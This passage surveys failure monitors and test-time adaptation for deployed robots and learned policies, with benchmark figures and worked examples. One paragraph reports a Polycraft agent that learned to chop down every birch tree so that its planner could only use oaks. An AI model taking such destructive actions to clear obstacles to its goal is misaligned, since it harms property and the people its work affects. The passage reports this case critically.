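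Acting also exposes a robot to changes that may not show in any image, such as weaker braking on wet leaves.

### Prediction errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. To detect a change in how the world responds, engineers can train a second model, *f*, to predict the next state from the current state and action. After each action, the monitor compares the prediction with the outcome:

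*e*ₜ = ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖ / *σ*

Here *σ* is the typical size of the error in familiar conditions. If the model predicts that braking will slow the robot from 1.5 to 0.9 metres a second, with a *σ* of 0.05, but the robot is still moving at 1.2 on wet leaves, the error is 0.3 metres a second, or 6*σ*.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If a worn motor leaves the robot 0.01 metres per second slower than predicted at each step, each error is only 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. Over 100 steps, these errors add up to 1.0 metres per second, while independent noise adds up to a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second.

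The robot has to act before it can measure the prediction error, and the action has to involve whatever has changed. A robot that never brakes hard will not discover that its wheels have poor grip. The error is also a poor measure of harm. The CartPole agent kept its pole balanced when gravity doubled, and some harmless events, such as a pedestrian's change of direction, are hard to predict. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes these detectors as computationally demanding and noisy when the model has to predict camera images. Much recent work on robot arms therefore monitors the policy itself.

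### Sentinel: consistent plans and visible progress

Many vision-language-action policies produce a short plan of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans therefore overlap, and a policy whose plans keep differing for the same moment is often failing or about to fail. For example, one plan might put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the next might put it at 10, 9 and 8 cm for the same three moments.

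*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines this signal with a check on progress. Its consistency monitor, STAC, samples many possible plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between successive sets where the plans overlap in time. A policy can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by placing a lid beside a box and stopping. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. Neither part needs examples of failure. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks, such as closing a box and covering an object, and on a physical robot that tucked in a chair.

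Other researchers have since tested STAC alone on newer policies, with mixed results. *SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, reports that on held-out tasks, STAC distinguished failed from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.85 for the policy π0-FAST but 0.48 for the related policy π0. These tests used 10 sampled plans at each step, rather than the original 256, because sampling slows a large policy down.

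The progress check is slow too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar monitor based on a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement, during which a delivery robot at walking pace would travel about 3.5 metres. Its *balanced accuracy* was 0.71, where chance is 0.5. This measure averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no false alarm. The test counted an attempt as failed after a single negative judgement, which probably increased false alarms.

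A policy's internal numbers also contain information about progress. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear model on successful attempts to estimate from these numbers how much of the task remained. If a task usually takes 40 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 30, so an estimate of 70% gives a lag of 0.45. In simulation, this score had an AUROC of 0.91 and took 0.026 milliseconds to compute. But it treats slowness as a sign of failure. After 60 seconds the expected remainder is −50%, so even a finished task has a lag of 0.5.

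### SAFE: a failure score from internal features

SAFE also uses the policy's internal features, but it learns from failures as well as successes. Its training data come from policies attempting several tasks, with each attempt labelled only as a success or a failure. A small network is trained on these data to give high scores throughout failed attempts and low scores throughout successful ones. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Another, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier moments. Both add less than a millisecond to each decision.

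The idea depends on failures in different tasks having similar features, so that a monitor trained on dropped pots might detect a dropped cup. Gu and colleagues tested this by holding back whole tasks from training. In the LIBERO-10 simulator, they trained on seven tasks and tested on the other three. On a physical arm, they used 13 tasks, each with 30 successes and 30 failures, and held back three.

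The table compares SAFE-MLP with a Mahalanobis score based on distances to the features of both successful and failed attempts. The first row gives AUROC, and the others give balanced accuracy.

| Test | Mahalanobis, seen tasks | Mahalanobis, unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, average of four simulated settings | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
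| Park and colleagues, OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Park and colleagues, π0 on LIBERO-10 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Park and colleagues, π0.5 on VLABench | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

SAFE transferred to new tasks better than the distance score in most of these tests, but not on VLABench. Two groups promoting rival methods tested SAFE on physical robots, and their results vary even more. Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on one set of unseen tasks and 0.88 on another. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well SAFE's two versions told moments after a failure from normal ones and measured AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.51, though with just ten failed attempts per task.

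Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured warning time in simulation. With thresholds that raised false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, SAFE-LSTM had caught 37% of failures by the halfway point, and SAFE-MLP had caught 8%. By the end, SAFE-LSTM had caught 72% and SAFE-MLP 77%. SAFE's own thresholds are conformally calibrated on successful attempts at the seen tasks, so their false-alarm guarantee does not automatically extend to a new task.

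### VLA-FAIL: two signals without failure data

Collecting examples of failure can be costly or dangerous, so Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL, a monitor that does not need them. It raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold.

One of VLA-FAIL's scores is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's current features and those of its fine-tuning data. VLA-FAIL keeps separate averages for each position in the plan, because a movement two seconds ahead involves different features from the next movement, and it uses the largest of the distances. Many policies generate plans from random noise, which would alter the features, so VLA-FAIL computes them from the same noise every time.

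The other score compares two successive plans, as STAC does, but uses only the plan the policy produced at each step. It divides the disagreement by how far the arm is moving, so a 2 cm disagreement counts as 0.1 during a 20 cm movement and 1.0 during a 2 cm one. Since a sound policy sometimes replans, the score is a running average in which each new value has a weight of 10%. One disagreement of 1.0 raises the average from 0 to 0.1, and five in a row raise it to 0.41.

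Using one plan can also avoid a false alarm. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Before it commits, half of the sampled plans go left and half go right, and afterwards all go left. STAC registers this change in the distribution, but comparing two successive single plans shows no change if both go left. Seligmann and colleagues suggest this is one reason their consistency score beat STAC on nearly all their physical tasks.

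Those tests covered two policies and six tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening drawers, with about 80 attempts per task. The table averages the published figures over the six tasks. Precision–recall area summarises how many alarms are correct and how many failures the monitor catches, and higher values are better. Detection time runs from 0 to 1, with a missed failure counted as 1.

| Policy | Score | Precision–recall area | Detection time |
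|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| π0.5 | VLA-FAIL | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| π0.5 | Plan consistency alone | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| π0.5 | Feature distance alone | 0.72 | 0.33 |

With π0.5, plan consistency alone was on average more accurate than the combination and just as fast. The combination did better on tasks where the policy kept repeating the same failed movement, because a policy that does this can still have perfectly consistent plans. Precision–recall area also depends on how often the policy fails, so these figures are not comparable with the AUROCs for SAFE.

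VLA-FAIL adds only one to three milliseconds to a decision. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss failures in which a policy confidently stops early or ignores its instructions, because the policy's features and plans may both look normal.

### ReAP: predicting what an action will do

These monitors mostly assess the current state of an attempt. A gripper may be in a good position, with normal features, when the policy proposes a movement that will knock over a glass. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) tries to raise the alarm before that movement begins.

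ReAP works in two stages:

1. A detector learns from successful and failed attempts to turn camera images into a compact description and a risk between 0 and 1. The target is always 0 for a success and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failure.
2. A predictor takes the current description and the proposed movements, and estimates what the description will be after the robot has carried them out. The detector then assigns a risk to that predicted description.

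The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. Liu and colleagues tested four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. Their main measure, time-weighted accuracy, gives half as much credit for catching a failure halfway through an attempt as for catching it at the start. The table shows their results averaged over the four combinations. RND is a novelty score, and FIPER combines novelty with uncertainty about the plan.

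| Monitor | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | First alarm, as share of attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| FIPER | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ReAP, current risk only | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| ReAP, predicted risk only | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| ReAP, both | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Without its predictor, ReAP still had most of its advantage over the older monitors. Adding the predictor improved accuracy slightly and made the first alarm come earlier, by about a twelfth of an attempt on average. Replacing the proposed movements with movements from another attempt at the same task lowered the predictor's time-weighted accuracy from 0.68 to 0.62 in one setting, which shows that the predictor uses the proposed movements.

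An early alarm is useful only if it is accurate. In these tests, STAC's first alarms came 24 to 35% of the way through failed attempts, earlier than most of ReAP's, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.51 to 0.58.

On a physical robot, ReAP had the best time-weighted accuracy at stacking plates and picking up cubes, but SAFE-MLP was better at folding cloth. Liu and colleagues trained the monitor on successes and failures from those same tasks, so the test was easier than SAFE's, which used unseen tasks. They only recorded the alarms, so the experiment did not test whether a warning would have prevented a failure.

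Like the dynamics model used to detect novelty in reinforcement learning, ReAP's predictor can be wrong when conditions differ from those in its training. If the floor becomes slippery, a predictor trained on a dry floor may still forecast a safe outcome. Comparing its forecasts with what happens next could reveal the change, but only after the robot has moved.

### Novelty or coming failure

Gu and colleagues argue against treating novelty as failure in a general-purpose robot, because such a robot will often be given new tasks and may succeed at many of them. If it raised an alarm at every new cup, it would be useless. A robot can also fail in familiar situations. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tasks, the robot sometimes spilled coffee beans while making ordinary movements, and few of the monitors detected this reliably.

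However, a monitor trained to predict failure depends on what its designers counted as failure, which in the experiments above was not completing the task. By that standard, a delivery robot succeeds if it drives over a live power line and reaches the customer, and fails if it stops in front of the line. The failures used in training may also include nothing like the power line.

Engineers could use both kinds of alarm and have the robot respond differently to each. Novelty alone might make the robot slow down and record the scene, while a high risk of failure might make it stop. To do this, engineers would need to label hazardous attempts separately from incomplete ones.

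### Continuing, slowing, stopping or asking

An alarm is useful only if a better action is available. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100 (in any unit), slowing down causes a loss of 1 from the delay and prevents 70% of failures, and stopping prevents them all. Stopping causes a loss of 5 on a pavement but 60 on a tram track. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

| Probability of failure | Continue | Slow down | Stop on a pavement | Stop on a tram track |
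|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1.6 | 5 | 60 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 5 | 60 |

At 2% the robot should slow down. At 30% it should stop if it is on a pavement, but if it is on a tram track it should keep moving slowly until it is off the track. Stopping at every alarm would be the worst choice in three of the four cases.

Stopping also takes a distance of *v*² / (2*a*), where *v* is the robot's speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot that can decelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared stops in 0.75 metres. On leaves that cut its deceleration to a third, it needs 2.25 metres. The change in dynamics that triggers the alarm can therefore also make stopping less effective.

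A *fallback* controller is a simpler program that takes over after an alarm. It needs enough time and space to bring the robot to safety, and it should not depend on the component that has failed. If the camera is covered in mud, a fallback that uses the same camera offers little protection.

Most published detection times are measured from the start of the attempt, so we can't tell from them whether a robot has this much time. An alarm 40% of the way through could come before or after the robot drops a cup. Some researchers, including Gu and colleagues, also mark when each failure happened, which lets us measure how much warning a monitor gives.

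A person can often resolve a situation that neither controller can handle, but one person can help only a limited number of robots. If each of 100 robots requests help once every two hours and each request takes a minute, one operator is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. If a storm makes every robot request help every ten minutes, the company needs at least ten operators.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

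On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across a large part of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

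According to this account, the cars had a suitable rule for dark signals, but the way they confirmed it caused the trouble. Asking for confirmation is sensible when one car meets one broken signal, but it can fail when hundreds of signals go dark together. Removing the request would also be risky, because a car that misjudged an intersection would then cross without a check. A company could test for this problem before deployment by simulating an event that affects the whole fleet and measuring how long the cars wait.

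### Evidence for a safety case

Before a company deploys a robot among people, engineers often have to argue in a *safety case* that it is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a structured argument backed by documented evidence. The argument supports a claim of safety only within the robot's *operational design domain*, the conditions for which it is approved, such as dry pavements in daylight at up to 6 km/h.

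The approved conditions can differ from the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, so a Chinese sign is outside its approved conditions. A rare European sign is inside them, but the detector may never have learned it because the training set contained so few examples. Conversely, if a robot's training images include night scenes but its approval covers only daylight, a dark street may receive a low novelty score. A clock or light sensor would be a better monitor for the daylight limit.

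Engineers also have to set requirements for each component based on the hazards it could contribute to. Suppose a delivery robot meets a dangerous novelty once every 1,000 hours, and the company will accept one resulting accident every 100,000 hours. The monitor and the response together can then fail in at most 1% of these encounters. A monitor that missed 20% of the dangers would allow 20 accidents every 100,000 hours, even with a perfect fallback.

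Testers would need about 300 independent dangerous cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The physical-robot experiments described above are much smaller and include many misses. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety around people.

Hodge and colleagues add that people independent of the developers should test a model before deployment, on data the developers did not have. During operation, the system should log any evidence that an assumption in the safety case is no longer true. The company also needs a plan for responding to alerts that specifies what to do immediately, how to judge the impact and how to fix the cause. If the fix involves retraining the policy, the policy's internal features will change, so engineers will have to refit and retest any monitor that uses them, including SAFE and VLA-FAIL.

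## Adapting to new inputs

A safe response to an alarm gets a delivery robot through one incident. But if rain sets in for the winter, or the city installs its new gate on every route, the robot will keep meeting the same problem until it adapts. Engineers can let it change how it processes images, which classes it recognises, how it predicts the effects of its actions, or how it moves.

### Test-time training

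*Test-time adaptation* updates a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. In one form, *test-time training*, the network first learns its main task together with a second task that needs no human labels, such as working out how far an image has been rotated. After deployment, the software in this example rotates each new image by a known amount, measures the network's error on the second task, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, notes that such methods update only the parameters that the two tasks share.

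Engineers hope that shared features which work again for predicting an image's rotation in the rain will also work better for recognising pedestrians. But *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) points out that progress on predicting rotation can come at the expense of recognising pedestrians.

### Lowering entropy with TENT

Wang and colleagues' own method, TENT (from "test entropy"), works on an ordinary trained classifier. It uses confidence as a substitute for labels, because confident predictions are more often correct. The loss is the entropy of the predictions, averaged over a batch of images:

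*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers, whose adjustable parameters make up less than 1% of the total. Such a layer converts each feature value *h* into

*h*′ = *γ* (*h* − *μ*) / *σ* + *β*

An ordinary network keeps the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* from its training data. TENT recalculates both from the current batch, then moves *γ* and *β* a small step *η* in the direction that lowers the entropy:

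*γ* ← *γ* − *η* ∂*H*/∂*γ*  and  *β* ← *β* − *η* ∂*H*/∂*β*

Suppose a classifier has one feature and two classes, "pedestrian" and "bin", and the probability of "pedestrian" is 1 / (1 + exp(−*h*′)). In dry weather the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Rain lowers the feature to 7 for a pedestrian and 5 for a bin. At first *γ* is 1 and *β* is 0.

| Stage | Pedestrian: *h*′ | Pedestrian: probability of "pedestrian" | Bin: *h*′ | Bin: probability of "pedestrian" |
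|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training statistics (10 and 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Batch statistics (6 and 1) | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.27 |
| After one step with *η* = 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.75 | −1.10 | 0.25 |

The batch statistics correct the pedestrian's label. The gradient ∂*H*/∂*γ* is −0.20 for each image, so the step raises *γ* to 1.10 and makes both predictions more confident. The gradients for *β* cancel. In practice the steps are much smaller.

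The same calculation goes wrong if both images show pedestrians. The batch statistics still put one of them at −1, and the step makes the network more confident that this pedestrian is a bin. A robot's consecutive frames often show only one or two kinds of object, so such batches are likely. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small batches, unbalanced classes and correlated inputs can reduce or reverse the benefit of adaptation.

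TENT reduced the average error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone. It updates the network once per batch, after predicting, so each update affects only later batches. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the network's predictions were wrong to begin with, so TENT mostly reinforced mistakes.

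TENT updates the network on every batch, without needing a trigger. If a batch contains the fallen power line, the loss pushes the network towards a confident answer from its existing classes. This could also weaken a detector that relies on low confidence to spot unfamiliar objects.

### Collapse on long streams

The ImageNet-C tests reset the model to its original weights for each type and severity of corruption, but a deployed robot would keep adapting as conditions changed. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a test with streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually fades into the next. They say a model has *collapsed* when it becomes less accurate than the same network without adaptation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

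| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

TENT, CoTTA and several other methods collapsed, although CoTTA includes protection against this. EATA, which ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions and penalises large changes to the weights, did not collapse on this network. On a vision transformer, however, EATA too did worse than the unadapted model, scoring 38.5% against 42.0% on the medium stream.

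Collapse happens because the model trains on its own predictions, including the wrong ones. A wrong but confident prediction shifts the weights in a way that makes similar mistakes more likely in the next batch. The loss also does not penalise a network for giving every image the same label with complete certainty, because the entropy of those predictions is zero. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes collapsed models as predicting only a few classes for all inputs.

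Adaptation can fail abruptly. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results for the adaptation method TENT on a vision transformer tested on 15 corruptions in sequence. TENT beat the unadapted network on the first four and did slightly worse on the fifth. On the sixth, its error reached 99.7%, and it never recovered. Its average error was 87.1%, compared with 60.2% without adaptation. The paper's remedy is to have people label a few inputs during adaptation.

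### Resetting the model

RDumb restores the model's original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It works because the model adapts quickly and degrades more slowly. On held-out corruptions, the method underlying RDumb reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images. A robot processing ten frames a second would reach that point in about 21 minutes and reset about every 107 minutes. The exact interval mattered little between 500 and 2,000 steps, where accuracy in the tuning test was between 46.0% and 46.7%, but resetting every 125 steps lowered it to 42.1%.

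Resetting limits the damage but does not guarantee a benefit. With one transformer on the hard stream, RDumb reached 8.0% accuracy, while the unadapted network reached 9.3%.

Lim and colleagues object that a fixed schedule may reset too early or too late, and that a full reset also discards useful learning. Their method averages the logits over a batch, converts the result into probabilities *p̂*, and measures how concentrated they are:

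*C* = Σ *p̂*ᵢ ln *p̂*ᵢ

With three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give *C* = −1.03, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give −0.11. The method resets when *C* rises above its running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin, and restores more of them when the rise is larger. Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the previous best result on CCC's hard stream. If that figure is relative, it amounts to a few percentage points, because accuracies on that stream are so low. A street that really contains only pedestrians could cause an unnecessary reset.

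### A teacher that does not change

CoTTA and similar methods use two copies of the network. The *student* learns from the predictions of a *teacher*, whose weights follow a slow average of the student's:

*θ*_teacher ← *β* *θ*_teacher + (1 − *β*) *θ*_student

Here *β* is typically 0.999. After *n* steps, the original weights' direct share of the teacher is *β*ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. With batches of 64 frames, 5,000 steps would take the robot about nine hours. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students' weights, including their errors.

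*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets *β* to 1, which freezes the teacher. The student can still improve because it has to match the teacher's outputs across differently altered versions of an image. On five long benchmarks, with batches of 64 images, freezing the teacher raised the average accuracy of four methods by 2.4 to 12.2 percentage points, to between 44.5% and 50.4%. The unadapted networks averaged 36.4% and TENT 17.4%. RDumb, a plain resetting method published three years earlier, averaged 53.3%, the best result at that batch size.

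Freezing the teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. On a long ImageNet-C stream, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%.

Choosing among these methods is difficult without labels. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical image segmentation, found performance highly sensitive to the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of layers updated. Engineers usually tune such settings on labelled validation data, which they lack here. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* shows that sometimes no selection method can succeed, because two deployments can produce the same unlabelled evidence but require different actions. For example, two cities might use identical kerb markings, but one permits stopping there and the other forbids it. A robot would need outcomes, labels or a copy of the local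 rules to tell them apart.

### Adding a class

Adjusting normalisation layers cannot give the robot a label for power lines. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, describe a cycle for extending the list of classes:

1. The classifier labels familiar objects and rejects unfamiliar ones.
2. People label the rejected images, or a selection of them.
3. The system adds the new classes and continues with the longer list.

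Adaptation starts when the classifier rejects an input as unfamiliar, and a person must then label it. Updating the classifier can take much less time than obtaining that label. Bendale and Boult represent each class by the average of its features and reject an input that is too far from every average. They can then add a new class, such as "power line", by computing its average, without retraining the features.

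A neural network that trains only on the new class may lose old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose an image of a pedestrian produces logits of 4, 1 and 1 for the three old classes and 0 for "power line". Training only on power lines rewards the network for raising the new logit on every image. If that logit rises by 6 on the pedestrian image, the probability assigned to "pedestrian" falls from about 0.90 to 0.12. Engineers can reduce the problem by mixing stored images of the old classes into the training data.

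Freezing the features also helps. Sójka and colleagues note that many recent methods for learning classes in sequence do this and train only the final classification step. But the old features may not separate the new class from the old ones. Even where they do, some inputs from an old class can be misclassified as the new one. Suppose bicycles have average features of (8, 1) and the company adds scooters, which average (5, 0). A bicycle at (6, 1) is 2 units from the bicycle average but only 1.4 from the scooter average, so the robot now classifies it as a scooter.

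### Revising rules with WorldCloner

The new gate also has a new mechanism, so the robot cannot get through just by naming it. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) addresses such changes with WorldCloner, which combines a neural policy with explicit rules. Each rule specifies the states in which it applies, an action, and the resulting change.

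One rule might be that driving forward moves the robot 1 metre when it is between 0 and 10 metres along a path. If the robot tries to drive forward at the 7-metre mark but does not move, that single observation is enough for WorldCloner to split the rule into two, for positions on either side of 7 metres, and add a third rule that driving forward at 7 metres has no effect.

Learning is switched off and resumes only when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions for the same state keep failing on repeated visits. The policy then trains on 60% real experience and 40% simulated practice generated by the revised rules. Its feedback is the observed next states and rewards.

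Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with two reinforcement-learning systems in NovGrid, a simple grid world. PPO learns a policy without a world model. DreamerV2 learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely in simulation. The table gives the number of real steps each system needed after a change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
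|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner updated its rules after one observation, but its policy took much longer to adapt. At ten actions a second, 83,000 steps take 2.3 hours and 1,070,000 take about 30. WorldCloner's clearest advantage over DreamerV2 was in computation. In the key-change test, it made 1.63 million policy updates, while DreamerV2 made 382 million.

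The harmless lava shows the weakness of waiting for a failed prediction before adapting. The old route still worked, so no prediction failed until an agent happened to step on the lava. PPO and WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react. DreamerV2's world model kept predicting that lava was dangerous, so the agent never stepped on it.

Simulated practice can also reinforce an incorrect rule. When Balloch and colleagues increased the share of simulated practice, the agent did not fully recover its performance. In the tests, WorldCloner received object types and positions as symbols, whereas a delivery robot would have to extract them from camera images. Once learning has resumed, a single misreading could create a false rule.

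### Planning, exploring and learning together

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, use planning first and leave slow trial-and-error learning until last. Their agent stores facts about the world along with the conditions and effects of each action. Its response depends on what fails:

- **It finds no plan.** The agent explores, for instance by entering another room or interacting with an unfamiliar character.
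- **A condition for the next action does not hold.** It corrects its facts and makes a new plan.
- **An action has some unexpected effects.** It rewrites the description of the action and makes a new plan.
- **An action has no effect.** It can repeat the action, look for a missing condition, or try related actions. If these fail, it uses reinforcement learning to find another way to achieve the effect.

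A robot that pushed the new gate and failed to open it would follow the last of these. It might discover how the bar works by trying actions it already uses on other gates.

The main tests took place in Polycraft, a world based on Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and builds a pogo stick. An independent team evaluated the agent on 288 changes, 216 of which the developers had seen. Each change appeared in three 50-game tournaments and took effect after the first 5 to 20 games. A detection counted as correct only if the agent raised an alarm after the change and none before it.

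| Agent | Tournaments with correct detection (%) | Games won after the change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning only | 83.3 | 64.4 |
| With a model of other characters' behaviour | 86.1 | 64.0 |
| With reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 66.6 |
| With both | 88.7 | 61.9 |

Each version was evaluated only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. The type of change mattered far more than the version. The symbolic agent won 94.4% of games when a known character behaved differently, but only 41.1% when the environment itself changed, such as when wind altered the agent's movement. In a separate test on four changes that required learning, reinforcement learning raised success rates from 0–5% to 10–59%.

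Learning sometimes produced strange solutions. One test added birch trees, which yielded no rubber, to the familiar oaks. The agent learned to chop down every birch so that the planner could only use an oak. That solved the task, but a delivery robot that removed every obstacle to its plan would cause serious damage. Goel and colleagues also warn that where actions are irreversible, exploration could make the task impossible to solve.

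### Rapid motor adaptation

Some changes require a response within a second. A legged robot that steps onto ice, for example, has no time to practise before its next step. *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), does most of the learning in a simulator.

Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator varies hidden conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength. One network compresses the true values into a short list of numbers, *z*, and the policy learns to choose movements from *z* and the robot's current state. A real robot cannot read the true values, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate *z* from recent states and actions by minimising

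‖*ẑ* − *z*‖²

where *ẑ* is its estimate. After deployment this network updates the estimate several times a second, using about half a second of movement. No alarm triggers the update, and it needs no labels or rewards.

A delivery robot could use the same idea for braking. On wet leaves, the new estimate should reflect the poor grip, and the policy could then start braking further from a kerb.

The networks' weights stay fixed after deployment, so the method could also count as a form of tolerance. Fixed weights keep the robot from forgetting earlier skills, but it can respond well only to conditions the simulator covered. Outside that range, the network still produces an estimate, which may be badly wrong. Different causes can also look alike. A heavy parcel and a weak motor both slow the robot's acceleration, but only the parcel lengthens its stopping distance with mechanical brakes. And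 because the estimate depends on movement, the robot has to touch the ice before it can respond.

### How false alarms corrupt adaptation

A false alarm may cause a robot with a fixed model to make one unnecessary stop. If the alarm triggers learning, the resulting changes to the model can persist and cause further errors.

In the earlier example of a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, only 0.18% of the flagged frames showed something new. If the robot trained on all of them as examples of a new class, without a person checking them first, it would learn to put familiar things, such as pedestrians in odd lighting, in that class. It would then miss more pedestrians, and the number of wrong examples would grow.

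Something similar may explain why Goel and colleagues' most complete agent detected changes best but won the fewest games. They suggest that its exploration altered the world and changed how other characters behaved. The agent flagged this behaviour as another novelty and explored further. Its published false-alarm rate was the lowest of all, at 1.6%, but that rate does not capture the problem because it counts only alarms raised before the real change.

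Even rare false alarms become likely over many games. In tournaments without any change, the agent with the model of other characters raised false alarms in 3 of 150 games, or 2%. If games were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 games would be 64%. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend cautious thresholds for detectors based on neural networks. But a higher threshold makes the agent miss or delay some adaptations it needs. The delivery company could instead let an alarm start data collection at once but require repeated evidence, or a person's approval, before changing the model.

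### Testing the changed model

Test results for the original model do not automatically apply to an adapted one, because adaptation can introduce new errors even when overall accuracy rises. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, for example, the adapted model may have corrected errors on 7% of inputs and introduced errors on another 5%. Sójka and colleagues measure these new errors with the *negative flip rate*, the share of inputs that the original model labelled correctly and the adapted one gets wrong. This rate rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers but stayed stable with frozen ones.

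For occasional changes, such as a new class, the company can test an updated copy before replacing the working model. The test should include the new objects, familiar ones in ordinary and bad weather, and cases that the old model handled correctly. It should also cover any novelty detector that uses the model's features or logits.

Continuous adaptation leaves no time for this. With a batch of 64 frames every 6.4 seconds, TENT would produce 13,500 versions of the model in a day. The company would have to test the updating procedure instead, on recordings at least as long as the period between resets. Shorter tests can favour the wrong method. In one of Sójka and colleagues' experiments, a slowly changing teacher beat a frozen one over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C but did far worse by 100 repetitions. The robot could also run the current model on a fixed set of labelled images at regular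 intervals and restore the original weights if accuracy dropped. This would detect forgetting, but not whether the model was handling new conditions correctly.

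## Testing agents with unannounced changes

Most of the tests so far measure either detection or adaptation. A deployed agent has to detect a change and then adapt to it, and the later it detects the change, the less time it has to recover. Evaluators test both together by changing the environment partway through a run without telling the agent.

### The SAIL-ON programme

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested agents with unannounced changes from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents and six others built the tests, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025). The programme kept the two groups apart to hide the changes from the agent builders, because a researcher who designs both an agent and its test knows which changes to expect.

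Agents also had to work in several domains, so their designers could not tailor them to one. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, CartPole, image recognition and recognising people's activities at home. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military one.

| Type | What changes | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act for themselves | The board has more columns |
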